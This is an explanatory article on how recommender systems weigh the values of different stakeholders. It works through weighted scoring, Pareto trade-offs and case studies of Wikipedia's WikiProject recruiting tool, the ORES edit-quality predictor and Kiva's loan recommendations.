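# Handling trade-offs among stakeholder values in deployed recommender systems

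## How recommender systems serve several groups at once

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, usually without that person having typed a search. The items may be posts, songs, news articles, loans or other people. Recommender systems fill the feeds of social networks, the front pages of online shops and the playlists of streaming services. They also influence which musicians find listeners and which borrowers find lenders. Anyone who affects or is affected by the recommendations is a stakeholder, including people who never use the app.

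Stakeholders differ in their values, the things a person or group considers important, such as enjoyment, income, fairness, or an informed public. Designers face a trade-off when serving one value or group better means serving another worse. Researchers were slow to study these trade-offs. For most of the field's history, they judged a recommender almost entirely by how well it served the person receiving the recommendations, and the term "multistakeholder recommendation" dates only from 2017.

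### From a pool of items to a ranked list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a survey by Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024), describes the steps that most large commercial recommenders broadly follow. Moderators and automatic filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then narrows the pool, which can run to billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model predicts what the user would do with each candidate. A formula combines these predictions into one score per item, and the system sorts the items by score. Many systems then reorder the list to serve a further aim, such as a mix of topics.

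The social network X has published code for its "For You" feed. According to the description released with the May 2026 version (X, 2026), the system collects recent posts from accounts the reader follows and adds posts from elsewhere on the network. A model then estimates the probability that the reader will take each of several actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, clicking on it, reporting it or blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocks and reports, and adds up the results. With invented weights of 1 for a like and −10 for a block, a post with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a block would score 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

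Nearly everything in that formula is a prediction of engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or others. The correlation isn't guaranteed, because people also click on things they regret. The formula also centres on the reader, and authors come into it mainly through later adjustments. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August 2026 code, the system can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. This helps the author but may make the feed worse for the reader.

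### Who has a stake

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest classification of the groups involved and illustrates it with an imaginary music streaming service. Consumers, here the listeners, receive the recommendations. Providers, such as recording artists, create the items or otherwise back them. Upstream stakeholders don't supply items but are affected through the providers, like a songwriter who earns royalties when the service plays someone else's recording of their song. Downstream stakeholders are affected by what consumers choose, like the owner of a concert venue where a recommended band might play. The system stakeholder is the organisation that runs the recommender. Third parties have no direct dealings with the system but have an interest in it. The paper's example of these comes from job recommendation, where government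 agencies enforce the law against discrimination in hiring.

| Stakeholder | Example | Goals | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Listener | Enjoyment, wellbeing, personal development | Ratings, reviews, sharing |
| Provider | Recording artist | Income, reputation | Exposure, playlist inclusion, revenue |
| Upstream | Songwriter | Income, recognition | Royalties |
| System | Streaming service | Income, customer loyalty | Revenue, customer retention |
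| Downstream | Concert venue | Income, planning its schedule | Ticket and merchandise sales |
| Third party | Anti-discrimination agency (job sites) | Equal treatment of applicants | Gap between groups in the chance that a recruiter contacts a qualified candidate |

The boundaries between roles are less firm than they look in a table. Burke and colleagues treat artists as providers in one place, but elsewhere they treat the record label as the provider and put artists upstream with the songwriters. The right description depends on who controls the recordings. Who pays is also a poor guide to the roles. On a recruitment site that suggests candidates to recruiters, the recruiter is the consumer and the job seekers are the providers, while the company with the vacancy, which pays for the service, is downstream.

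These groups' goals can easily conflict. A streaming service may earn more by favouring popular songs, but less-known artists then lose exposure (how often and how high in the list the system shows their work).

### From a value to a metric

Burke and colleagues propose evaluating such a system in four stages: identify the stakeholders, have them articulate their values, turn the values into metrics, and, if needed, aggregate the metrics into an overall objective. A metric is a measured quantity used to represent a value, such as clicks for interest. The team may return to an earlier stage, for example if an interview about values reveals a stakeholder nobody had listed.

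The search for stakeholders starts with the people who run the system, since they know where the items come from and their lawyers know which regulators matter. Consumers can then identify groups downstream of them, and providers can identify groups upstream. Burke and colleagues suggest that the interview sample is probably large enough once further participants raise no new values, goals or uses, a stopping rule familiar from social research. This rule only works if the sample is diverse, and the interviews may not happen at all. Burke and colleagues cite research in which industry practitioners reported little room for broad consultation, even when they thought it worthwhile.

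Stray and colleagues list about thirty values that might come up in recommender systems, grouped under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values such as labour and environmental sustainability. They combined four earlier compilations with the results of a workshop of about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society groups. Almost all of the participants worked in the United States, so they added material from African philosophy and feminist ethics to offset the bias. The list is meant as a starting point and is not ranked. Several of the values conflict with each other. For example, free expression conflicts with safety when one user's post threatens another, and privacy conflicts with usefulness when a platform could infer that someone has a disease early enough to help.

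Values at this level are too abstract to measure, so the method puts goals between values and metrics. Burke and colleagues work through one case. An artist values connection with listeners and also needs an income. A goal that serves both is to build an audience. Real audience growth takes a long time to show, so they construct a short-term proxy. Count as the artist's existing audience, A, everyone who played the artist's tracks more than some threshold number of times in the past month. Then count n, the people outside that audience to whom the system recommended a song by the artist and who listened to the end. The metric is

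m = n / |A|,

where |A| is the size of the existing audience.

Suppose an emerging artist has 200 regular listeners, and recommendations bring in 30 outsiders who hear a song through. The artist's score is 30 divided by 200, or 0.15. A star with two million regular listeners and 20,000 such outsiders scores 0.01. Dividing by audience size makes small artists' gains visible. The star's low score is no cause for alarm, because most potential fans already know the music. A high score doesn't mean that the new listeners are loyal, since someone who hears one song to the end may never come back.

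Every metric leaves such a gap, and optimisation tends to widen it. Stray and colleagues compare the problem to schools, where teachers start teaching to the test once scores decide which pupils advance, and the scores come to mean something else. Economists and computer scientists call this Goodhart's law. Metrics can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. If older people read more slowly, a system that takes reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. Burke and colleagues therefore want stakeholders to check each metric by looking at computed results and judging whether it separates outcomes that are good for them from bad ones.

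### Combining the metrics

A team can stop there and report a row of numbers, one per metric. Often, though, it has to choose between two versions of a system, and the recommender itself has to put one item above another. The commonest way to do either is a weighted sum. For a service that cares about listeners and artists, the score of a song might be

score = w1 × relevance + w2 × provider benefit,

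where relevance measures how well the song should suit the listener, provider benefit measures how much a recommendation would help the artist, and the weights w1 and w2 set the importance of each. Take three songs with invented values between 0 and 1.

| Song | Relevance | Provider benefit | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0.7, 0.3) | Score with weights (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
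| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Resulting order | | | A, B, C | B, A, C | C, B, A |

Each song ranks first in at least one column, although the songs and the listener are the same in all of them. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B leads A by only 0.01, and changing the weights to 0.72 and 0.28 would put A back ahead of B. Someone has to choose these weights, and the arithmetic doesn't determine what they should be. Their effect also depends on the units, so if the team rescaled provider benefit to run from 0 to 10, the same weights would express a quite different policy.

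Burke and colleagues describe several alternatives. A team can turn one metric into a constraint, for instance by requiring a minimum relevance and then choosing the most profitable item that meets it. It can ask experts to compare pairs of results and train a model on their judgements. It can also use voting methods, which researchers have explored with the microlending site Kiva.

### Which trade-offs are real

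A fourth song, D, has relevance 0.6 and provider benefit 0.5. Song B is higher on both, so D scores below B whenever both weights are positive. Recommending D instead of B is worse for both the listener and the artist. Switching between any two of A, B and C helps one side and hurts the other. These three songs make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which no stakeholder can gain without another losing.

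The distinction matters because an organisation often does not know whether it is on the frontier. If the service switches from recommending A to recommending D to help artists, relevance falls by 0.3 and provider benefit rises by 0.4. Switching to B would have lowered relevance by only 0.2 and raised provider benefit by 0.5, so part of the lost relevance was avoidable. Managers who are unaware of B may conclude that helping artists requires the full loss.

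The outcome depends on the form of the rule as well as on the weights, because the frontier can contain options that a weighted sum never ranks first. Suppose song E has relevance 0.5 and provider benefit 0.7. It is on the frontier because none of A, B and C beats it on both counts, but either B or C outscores it at every choice of weights. E wins if the rule instead uses a constraint, such as "the most relevant song with a provider benefit of at least 0.65".

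In a simulated example from Burke and colleagues, a system favours profitable items among those whose predicted rating exceeds a threshold. Profit peaks at a threshold of 4.5. At 3.0, the system can recommend very profitable items, but users turn many of them down. At 4.9, too few items qualify and profit suffers. Raising the threshold therefore benefits both users and the company up to 4.5, and profit and relevance conflict only above that point.

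The trade-off between users and items is also steeper when users have similar tastes. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) shows this with two items. If half the users strongly prefer the first and half the second, the system can give everyone their favourite, and both items do about as well as they could. If all users prefer the first item, anyone shown the second is less satisfied. The paper measures each user's satisfaction as a share of what their favourite item would give, and each item's benefit as a share of what it would get if the system showed it to everyone. When tastes are identical, the lowest user share and the lowest item share add up to barely more than 1, so guaranteeing each item half of its maximum means users lose about half of their satisfaction.

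They then built a prototype recommender for new research papers on the preprint server arXiv, and again found that groups of readers with similar interests faced steeper trade-offs than mixed groups. Their model assumes that a reader and a paper benefit equally from a good match. They expect fairness to items to harm users more when interests diverge, as when a platform earns more from one item than another. In theory, a rule that protects items can in the worst case send new users, whose tastes the system knows little about, the items nobody else wants. On average, the prototype did no such extra harm to these users.

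Mathematics can therefore rule out D, but the choice among A, B and C remains open. Stray and colleagues detail how a company might build a new value into its recommender, but their account begins after someone has decided to give that value priority. Their list of open problems starts with how to make that decision with all the stakeholders, because there is no widely agreed process for it. The gap remains in more recent work. *Fair Agents* (2026), which proposes a design in which several AI agents represent different stakeholders, notes that existing frameworks for such systems still do not cover the whole path from values through fair aggregation to evaluation.

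### What tests can show

Once a team has a candidate design, it usually tries it on past data. In a typical offline test, the team hides some of the choices that users made and checks how often the system places them near the top of its list. This measures accuracy, or whether the system picks suitable items. The test costs little to run, puts no users at risk, and weeds out bad designs. However, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that it takes behaviour as the truth about satisfaction. Clicks don't show how good people thought the recommendations were or how confident they felt in their choice. The records also come from an older system, so users could not click on items it never showed, and items low in its lists got less attention than they deserved.

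In an A/B test, the team randomly gives some users the changed system and others the existing one, then compares outcomes. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the change. Stray and colleagues describe how a news service might test a ranking with more political diversity. It would run a small A/B test, then gradually release the ranking to more users, with numerical guardrails that limit how far later changes may reduce diversity. If engagement drops, people inside the company negotiate over whether the added diversity is worth the loss. Releasing a system in stages and revising it in response to feedback is called iterative rollout, and its value depends largely on whose feedback the team uses.

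An A/B test can only compare what the team chooses to record, which is mostly what users do on the platform soon after the change. Effects on providers are harder to isolate. If a music service randomises listeners, the same artists appear in both halves of the test, so an artist's total income reflects both versions. Slow effects on a whole society are even harder to isolate, because the comparison group lives in that society too.

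Surveys can collect information that behavioural data leaves out. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks people to rate earlier recommendations. However, only a small fraction of users see the questions, the wording influences their answers, and some people give the answer that makes them look good. Companies also train models on the responses to predict how everyone else would have answered, but these predictions are another proxy that the team has to check.

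Even a perfectly accurate recommender may not be acceptable to stakeholders if they find it incompatible with their values. A streaming service could predict every play correctly while artists regard its treatment of them as unjust. Stray and colleagues add that stakeholders must also accept the method of measurement, so two metrics with identical statistical behaviour may not be interchangeable if stakeholders trust only one of them. A fairness metric does not establish acceptance either. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), a doctoral thesis, cites user studies in which people's idea of fairness was closer to privacy, inclusion and transparency than to the quantities researchers usually compute.

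The other question is the system's impact on people and the community. Answering it requires tracking incomes, habits or attitudes outside the recommender for longer than most product tests last.

The answers to both questions also depend on who designs the evaluation. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) observe that designers usually choose the idea, the metrics and the evaluation method, while users are research subjects, often without knowing it. Ekstrand and colleagues want users, providers and other affected people to take part as designers. Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design, a method that researchers applied to a recruiting tool for Wikipedia, also involves stakeholders while the algorithm is being designed.

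## Wikipedia: recommending new members to volunteer groups

Wikipedia's volunteer editors organise some of their work through WikiProjects, groups that look after the articles on one subject, such as military history or video games. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) presents a new method for designing algorithms around the values of the people they affect, and demonstrates it with a recommender that suggests new members to WikiProject organisers. The organisers are the recommender's consumers, and the "items" are other editors, who have their own reasons for joining a group or staying out of it.

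The method adapts value sensitive design, an approach to building technology that dates from the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) describe three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat throughout a project. In a conceptual investigation, designers identify the stakeholders and the values at stake. In an empirical one, they question or observe the stakeholders. In a technical one, they study how the technology's features help or harm those values. One case study by Friedman and her co-authors concerned web browser cookies and informed consent.

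Zhu and colleagues wanted the same attention to values in the design of algorithms. In their account, most machine learning starts by choosing one thing to predict, such as whether a job applicant will stay for a long time, and then learns from past human decisions. A single target leaves out much of what people care about, and past decisions carry old prejudices forward. Their method has five steps:

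1. Find out who the stakeholders are, what they want and where their aims conflict.
2. Choose algorithms that fit those values and build prototypes.
3. Work out with the community how to deploy the prototypes, find participants and collect feedback.
4. Release the system, listen to the feedback and revise.
5. Evaluate acceptance, accuracy and impact.

### What the groups wanted

WikiProjects were short of people. The number of projects had peaked at about 2,157, but by July 2017 only 506 were active, and only 12 percent of those had more than ten active members. An average of 38,628 people a month registered as editors on the English Wikipedia, so there were many potential recruits, but many soon left. New editors struggle with the site's rules, and a WikiProject can offer them collaborators, a list of tasks and some protection when other editors undo their work.

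More recruitment therefore suited everyone in principle. To see where interests diverged, the team relied on earlier research for the views of newcomers and of Wikipedia as a whole. They knew of no research on what organisers wanted from recruitment, so they posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active WikiProjects. Fifty-nine members of 17 projects replied, and 29 explicitly said they were interested in recruiting.

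Organisers tended to prefer experienced editors. One wrote that the best targets were editors with several dozen edits to video game articles, because they had already got used to Wikipedia's "arcane laws". Wikipedia as a whole had at least as much need to keep its beginners, because its pool of active editors was shrinking. Beginners also had a lot to gain from finding a mentor.

The other conflict was over what makes someone a good match. People join a group because they care about its subject or know its members. In an earlier analysis of 15 years of data from more than a thousand WikiProjects, newcomers with strong ties to either the subject or the members did well. But some organisers trusted only shared interests. A member of the military history project wrote that contact with its editors was not enough to show an interest in military history.

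Organisers also wanted to send the invitations themselves, although software could have found the candidates, written to them and suggested a mentor. One respondent did not want a system "to coldly spam invites by algorithm". Many asked to see each candidate's editing record and the reason for the recommendation as well as the name.

### Three rules for handling conflict

To turn these answers into a design, the team adapted "value dams and flows", a technique from value sensitive design. Chen and Zhu (2018), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, a second account of the same case, explain the metaphor. A strong objection from even a small percentage of stakeholders works like a dam and blocks an option. A favourable reaction from enough stakeholders works like a flow and carries an option through. Zhu and colleagues used three rules:

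- Drop any option that some stakeholders strongly oppose. This ruled out fully automatic invitations.
- Favour options that some stakeholders want and nobody strongly opposes. GroupLens' *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, a summary from the team's research group at the University of Minnesota, gives inexperienced recruits as the example. Organisers were lukewarm about them, but Wikipedia as a whole wanted to keep them, so they stayed in.
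- Where preferences vary, build rival designs and run them in parallel. The team did this with shared interests and personal ties.

Under the first rule, no benefit outweighs a strong objection, whereas in the weighted sum for songs and artists described earlier, a large enough benefit to one side can outweigh any harm to another. This protects minorities, but only if they get the chance to object. The team surveyed the organisers but inferred newcomers' wishes from earlier studies, so only the organisers had that chance. Someone must also decide how strong an objection has to be to count, and the rules don't determine what to do when every option meets strong opposition.

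### Four ways to find a recruit

The team first limited the lists to editors who had made at least five edits in the previous month and had never edited a WikiProject's own page, since editing one would suggest that they already knew about such groups. The team called people with 5 to 99 total edits "inexperienced newcomers" and people with 100 to 999 "experienced newcomers". It left out anyone with more than a thousand edits, reasoning that such editors have settled routines and probably already know about WikiProjects.

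Four algorithms then ranked the candidates for each project. The rule-based algorithm counted a person's recent edits to articles within the project's subject. The category-based algorithm described each editor and each project by 12 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of Wikipedia's top-level categories, which is a coarse way to tell hundreds of projects apart. It compared editors with projects using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two sets of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when they have no category in common.

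The other two algorithms looked for relationships with current members. The bonds-based algorithm counted a candidate's edits to members' personal discussion pages, which is how Wikipedia editors send each other messages. The co-edit algorithm compared the articles that a candidate and a member had edited:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / (√|A| × √|B|),

where A and B are the two sets of articles and A ∩ B is the set that both people edited. Suppose a candidate has edited 16 articles and a member 100, with 8 in common. The similarity is 8 / (4 × 10) = 0.2. If the member had edited 400 articles, the same overlap would give only 8 / (4 × 20) = 0.1, because someone who edits that widely will share articles with many people by chance. Zhu and colleagues class this as a measure of relationships, although two people can edit the same article without ever exchanging a word, so it also picks up shared interests.

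Experienced editors could easily have crowded out beginners in a single ranking. The team therefore ranked the two groups separately and took several names from each algorithm, which gave organisers about 12 candidates per batch. The list was a sortable table on a Wikipedia page, showing each person's registration date, number of edits, a reason for the recommendation and a link for sending an invitation.

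### Revising the tool between batches

Wikipedia's editors had reasons to be wary of outside changes. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, introduced an image viewer with defects that hid the authorship and licensing of photographs. The dispute over who could reject the software damaged trust between developers and editors. By 2017, Wikipedia's policies included a warning that researchers could lose their editing rights if their projects were disruptive.

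The team published its plan on a community site, asked for comments on several discussion boards, and let organisers opt in. The researcher who ran the tool also advertised it in the Signpost, the community's newspaper. Six WikiProjects were already using the tool when the researcher, writing as Bobo.03 (2017), invited more organisers to join in *A novel approach to recruit members for your project!*

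Zhu and colleagues delivered four batches over six months, each with a short survey, and changed the system after the first and second.

| When | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| After batch 1 | Organisers found explanations based on academic research unhelpful | New explanations of why each person might be useful to the project |
| After batch 1 | Some candidates had a record of vandalism, blocks or bans | A filter against anyone with a block, a ban or a warning |
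| After batch 1 | Some organisers could not follow the reasoning of the bonds-based and category-based algorithms | Temporary removal of both |
| After batch 2 | Organisers were mostly satisfied, but the team wanted better matches | Higher thresholds: the rule-based algorithm now required five edits to the project's articles in the previous month instead of one |
| After batch 2 | The category-based algorithm was still missing | Its return with a new explanation |

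An organiser from Women in Red, a project on Wikipedia's coverage of women, also complained in Bobo.03's article that the early lists were hard to interpret and full of people who had written about women for years but obviously didn't want to join. Later lists described candidates' interests, which helped.

Most of these changes served the organisers. The filter against warnings may have harmed some newcomers, because people who are still learning the rules are likely to break some. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that good-faith beginners left Wikipedia in large numbers after automated tools undid their edits.

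An earlier workshop paper, *Value Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu and Terveen, 2018), lists narrowing Wikipedia's gender gap and improving its coverage of topics as further goals for choosing candidates. Both seem to have been dropped, since neither appears in the selection rules or outcome measures that the full paper describes. A later experiment suggests that the coverage goal was feasible. *Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms* (Houtti, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month test of a recommender that suggests Wikipedia articles to edit. Steering editors towards neglected topics did not significantly reduce how many suggestions they took up.

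The workshop paper also describes a more cautious rollout, with a two-month pilot followed by a three-month wait in case unexpected effects appeared. During the experiments, the team regularly checked a dashboard of outcomes for unintended consequences.

### Ratings and invitations

Twenty-six organisers from 39 WikiProjects signed up, and 16 of them, from 18 projects, actively used the tool. They received 385 recommendations, gave 229 five-point ratings of how well a candidate fitted the project, and sent 100 invitations.

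| Algorithm | What it looked for | Average rating | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Recent edits to the project's articles | 3.24 | 47% |
| Co-edit | Articles in common with members | 2.76 | 28% |
| Category-based | Similar mix of broad topics | 2.36 | 16% |
| Bonds-based | Messages to members | 2.33 | 22% |

The simplest algorithm clearly performed best and was also the closest to what organisers had asked for in the survey, where one organiser had suggested inviting anyone with a couple of hundred edits on military history. The other three algorithms did not differ significantly from each other.

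The comparison isn't entirely fair. Zhu and colleagues don't report using the bonds-based algorithm again after its removal, so its scores apparently come only from the first batch, before the filter against vandals existed. The rule-based algorithm ran throughout, and its threshold was made stricter halfway. The ratings also come from only one side of the disagreement about matching, since organisers who doubted the importance of personal ties were judging candidates the system had chosen for those ties. Like the click-through rate to which Chen and Zhu compare it, the invitation rate measures what appealed to the consumer, which may not be what would have worked out best for the newcomer or the group.

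Zhu and colleagues report an overall invitation rate of 33 percent, but organisers sent 100 invitations from 385 recommendations, which is 26 percent. The paper doesn't state the base for the 33 percent, but the figure is the total in a table that sorts candidates by rating, so it most likely covers only the 229 candidates whom organisers rated. That would mean organisers invited about 76 of the rated candidates and 24 (about 15 percent) of the 156 unrated ones. If so, the rates for the four algorithms probably also leave out unrated candidates and overstate how often a recommendation led to an invitation.

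Organisers treated experienced and inexperienced newcomers almost identically. Experienced newcomers had an average rating of 2.85 and an invitation rate of 34 percent, compared with 2.88 and 32 percent for inexperienced ones. This is surprising because organisers had said in a survey that they preferred experienced newcomers. They may have cared less about experience when considering a particular person, or the organisers who signed up may have been unusually open to inexperienced newcomers. Separate rankings ensured that organisers saw inexperienced newcomers at all.

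Organisers did not invite 35 percent of the candidates they gave the top score, and Zhu and colleagues couldn't explain why.

The evidence of acceptance is mainly favourable survey answers and comments. Organisers praised the tool for finding people they would have missed, and several invited editors wrote back warmly. But everyone who used the tool had volunteered for it, and ten of the 26 volunteers never became active users. All three organiser testimonials in the evaluation also appear in the Signpost article that advertised the tool, which was published when only six projects had tried it. These testimonials show that early adopters liked the tool, but they are little evidence of the views of organisers who weren't interested or newcomers who ignored their invitations.

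### Whether the invitations worked

To measure impact, the team compared six groups of editors. For each group, it compared edits to the project's articles in the weeks before and after the recommendation or message. An editor was "qualified" if at least one algorithm had judged them suitable for a participating project.

| Group | Change in project edits, experienced | Change in project edits, inexperienced |
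|---|---|---|
| Qualified, no message and not shown to organisers (baseline) | −62% | −82% |
| Qualified, invited by an organiser | −19% | −81% |
| Qualified, shown to an organiser but not invited | −67% | −91% |
| Qualified, sent a standard invitation by a researcher | −67% | −88% |
| Qualified, thanked by a researcher | −96% | −66% |
| Not qualified (a random sample of 800) | −98% | −99% |

Activity fell in every group, as earlier research on Wikipedia newcomers would predict. Only the two figures for unqualified editors and the one for experienced editors whom an organiser had invited differ significantly from the baseline. These invited editors kept 81 percent of their earlier activity, while the baseline group kept 38 percent. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a 43 percent increase, but it is a difference of 43 percentage points, and the invited editors kept more than twice as much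 of their activity. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 74 points. It is also one of twenty comparisons with the baseline, of which about one would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance even if no group differed. This one passed a 1 percent test, which makes chance a less likely explanation but still a possible one.

A more serious problem is that organisers chose whom to invite, which is the first of four explanations Zhu and colleagues offer for the result. The tool linked to each candidate's discussion page, so organisers could read about candidates' history and pick the most promising. The other three explanations are that organisers helped the recruits after they joined, that an invitation from a respected editor was motivating, and that most organisers wrote a personal message instead of using the template.

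Selection alone could produce numbers like these. Suppose that invitations had no effect and organisers merely divided the candidates into a more and a less promising group. The two groups together should then look roughly like the baseline. If organisers invited a quarter of the experienced candidates, the average share of activity kept by everyone on the lists would be

0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.45.

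The baseline figure is 0.38 (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.56), so the whole pool of candidates may have been no more active than people who were not contacted.

The researchers' own invitations are better evidence, because the team chose the recipients at random from qualified editors who were not on the organisers' lists. These invitations had no detectable effect, but they came from a stranger, used a template and led to no further help, since the team's protocol didn't allow for replies to questions. They therefore can't show what a personal invitation from an organiser would do. To test that, Zhu and colleagues propose asking organisers to mark everyone they would like to invite, then randomly assigning those people to a personal invitation, a standard one, a thank-you message or nothing.

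Beginners received invitations about as often as experienced editors but showed no gain. The paper suggests they were too new to make use of the opportunity. One replied that they couldn't help because they couldn't find the project page. Selection could also explain the result, because organisers have little information for judging candidates who have made only a few dozen edits. Equal treatment in the rankings and invitations did not lead to equal benefit, and the conflict between organisers' preference for experience and Wikipedia's need to keep beginners remained largely unresolved.

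Larger randomised trials also suggest that beginners are hard to retain. Bayer (2021), in *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention*, reviews an experiment with 57,084 new accounts on the French Wikipedia. Welcome messages had no significant effect on whether people made an edit within a week or how long they spent contributing, and an offer of mentorship made no difference. Bayer (2024), in *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors*, reviews a trial of a page that suggests tasks to new editors on 27 other Wikipedias. An invitation to the page raised the odds of a first edit within a day by 1 percent but did not change retention or the number of edits, although a smaller trial on four Wikipedias had found gains in both. The newcomers in these trials had not been matched to a group, so the results don't show whether experienced WikiProject recruits benefit.

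The team also checked whether recruits moved their effort from the rest of Wikipedia to the project. They found no significant fall in outside edits and concluded that the project's gain had not reduced work elsewhere on Wikipedia. The data are too noisy to support this conclusion. For invited experienced editors, the confidence interval for the difference from the baseline includes both a complete loss of outside edits and a large increase.

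### Costs and unsolved problems

Zhu and colleagues say their method may require more resources than ordinary machine learning, because designers must gather information from stakeholders and keep involving them. This project took nine months of design, deployment and evaluation for 16 active users. They aim for progress and do not expect to remove every bias or harm. They recommend the method for problems with no clear right answer to learn from, such as deciding who would suit a group, and say it needs testing in other settings.

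They also had trouble explaining the algorithms well enough for organisers to criticise them usefully. The bonds-based algorithm, for example, was dropped because some organisers found its reasoning confusing, even though earlier research supported the idea behind it. Even when people understand an algorithm, designers have no general way to translate a comment such as "these candidates aren't really interested" into a change to a formula or threshold.

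A researcher can read every comment from 16 organisers, but Zhu and colleagues do not know how to combine the views of very large numbers of people who disagree and take part to different degrees. Letting each person adjust their own version is not enough, because a recruiting algorithm affects the whole group. They add that companies and governments may deliberately hide how their algorithms make decisions, a problem they think only legislation can address.

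The study also didn't compare the recruiting tool with one built in the ordinary way, so the organisers' approval doesn't show that Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design produces more acceptable systems than other approaches. The record of complaints and changes is better evidence for the method, because accuracy tests on old data would probably not have revealed that organisers objected to automatic invitations or found the explanations useless.

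### Conflicts over an edit-quality predictor

Several of the same researchers later studied a Wikipedia algorithm that was already in wide use. The Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES) predicts the quality of edits and articles, and other tools use its predictions to help reviewers decide which edits to check first. It had been running since 2015 and covered 42 languages. For *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 people about ORES, including Wikimedia Foundation staff, volunteer developers, outside researchers and editors.

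The team had expected these groups to emphasise different values but found no obvious conflict between them. Five values recurred among interviewees, who wanted ORES and the tools built on it to reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave final decisions to humans, support different ways of working, encourage a diverse range of editors, and help establish which people and algorithms the community can trust. The wish for human control matches the WikiProject organisers' demand to send their own invitations.

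This agreement may partly reflect who took part. Smith and colleagues found it especially hard to recruit newcomers, who are most likely to lose their work because of a wrong prediction. ORES's creator, Aaron Halfaker, was an interviewee and an author of the paper, but did not analyse the interviews or write up the results. The team posted a draft for the wider community, and the editors who responded endorsed the five values.

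The conflicts were between values, and the same person could hold both. For example, reviewers want to remove bad edits quickly, but a developer worried that well-meaning editors get discouraged when their work disappears within seconds. The developer suggested that some corrections could wait an hour or even a day, which would leave more errors on Wikipedia in the meantime.

Halfaker also wanted anyone to be able to experiment with ORES, which conflicted with protecting the community. On the Spanish Wikipedia, a developer built Patrobot, which automatically undid any edit that ORES rated as more likely than not to be vandalism. At that setting, only about 25 percent of the edits it undid were damaging. The bot ran for weeks, and the community could not switch it off. The same predictions would have done less harm in a list for human reviewers, who could have ignored the false alarms. Several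 editors preferred such lists to include too many edits rather than miss more vandalism.

Openness also conflicted with the distribution of power. Anyone may use ORES, but few people have the knowledge to build or change its models, and Halfaker was uneasy about having so much influence over it. Smith and colleagues suggest letting communities choose between models according to their own priorities. A community could ask for the model that makes the fewest errors of a particular kind about newcomers, with an overall error rate below 10 percent. Editors would then have a say without having to write code, but they would still need to understand what they were giving up. GroupLens (2020) describes the interviews as completing only the first step of the method, so the interviews did not test whether such a choice would work.

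The last conflict concerned what information the model should use. Warnings on an editor's record help predict whether their next edit will be bad. Halfaker left them out because ORES was meant to evaluate the edit, not the person's "rap sheet", and estimated that doing so nearly doubled the number of edits reviewers had to check. ORES still uses an editor's registration status and experience, which may disadvantage newcomers as a group. By contrast, the WikiProject tool, which Halfaker also helped design, excluded anyone who had received a warning.

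## Kiva: fairness among borrowers, lenders and partners

Kiva is a US nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, from $25, to borrowers who have little access to banks. By early 2026 its 2.1 million lenders had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries, with a repayment rate of 96.4 percent, according to *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026). Academic researchers have studied how to recommend these loans fairly since at least 2018. They have interviewed staff, simulated algorithms on past lending data and held design workshops. Only one of the fairness measures they describe testing, an extra row of loans on the website, reached lenders.

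On Kiva, lenders are the consumers and borrowers are the providers. Outside the United States, borrowers go through a lending partner, typically a local non-governmental organisation or microfinance institution, which helps them apply and repay. *The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023) explains that many partners pay borrowers before Kiva's lenders fund the loans. If lenders then ignore a loan, the borrower keeps the money, but the partner has less to lend to the next applicant. The people who lose most from a bad ranking may therefore be applicants who are not on the website.

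One employee told Smith and colleagues that Kiva tries to keep slightly more loans on the site than lenders can fund, so some loans will always miss their target. Kiva typically lists a loan for 30 days, and the ranking influences which loans run out of time. Employees also described lenders who would not support a beauty salon because it didn't feel important, and said that loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia filled more slowly than loans in Africa. A borrower who doesn't smile in the photograph, perhaps because of local custom, may attract less money. *Mitigating Bias in Online Microfinance Platforms* (2020) also cites evidence that Kiva lenders prefer borrowers from cultures similar to their own.

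A recommender trained on past lending learns these habits. It shows popular kinds of loan more often, which brings them more money and adds to the data favouring them, while borrowers with less popular loans keep waiting for funding.

### What fairness means to Kiva's staff

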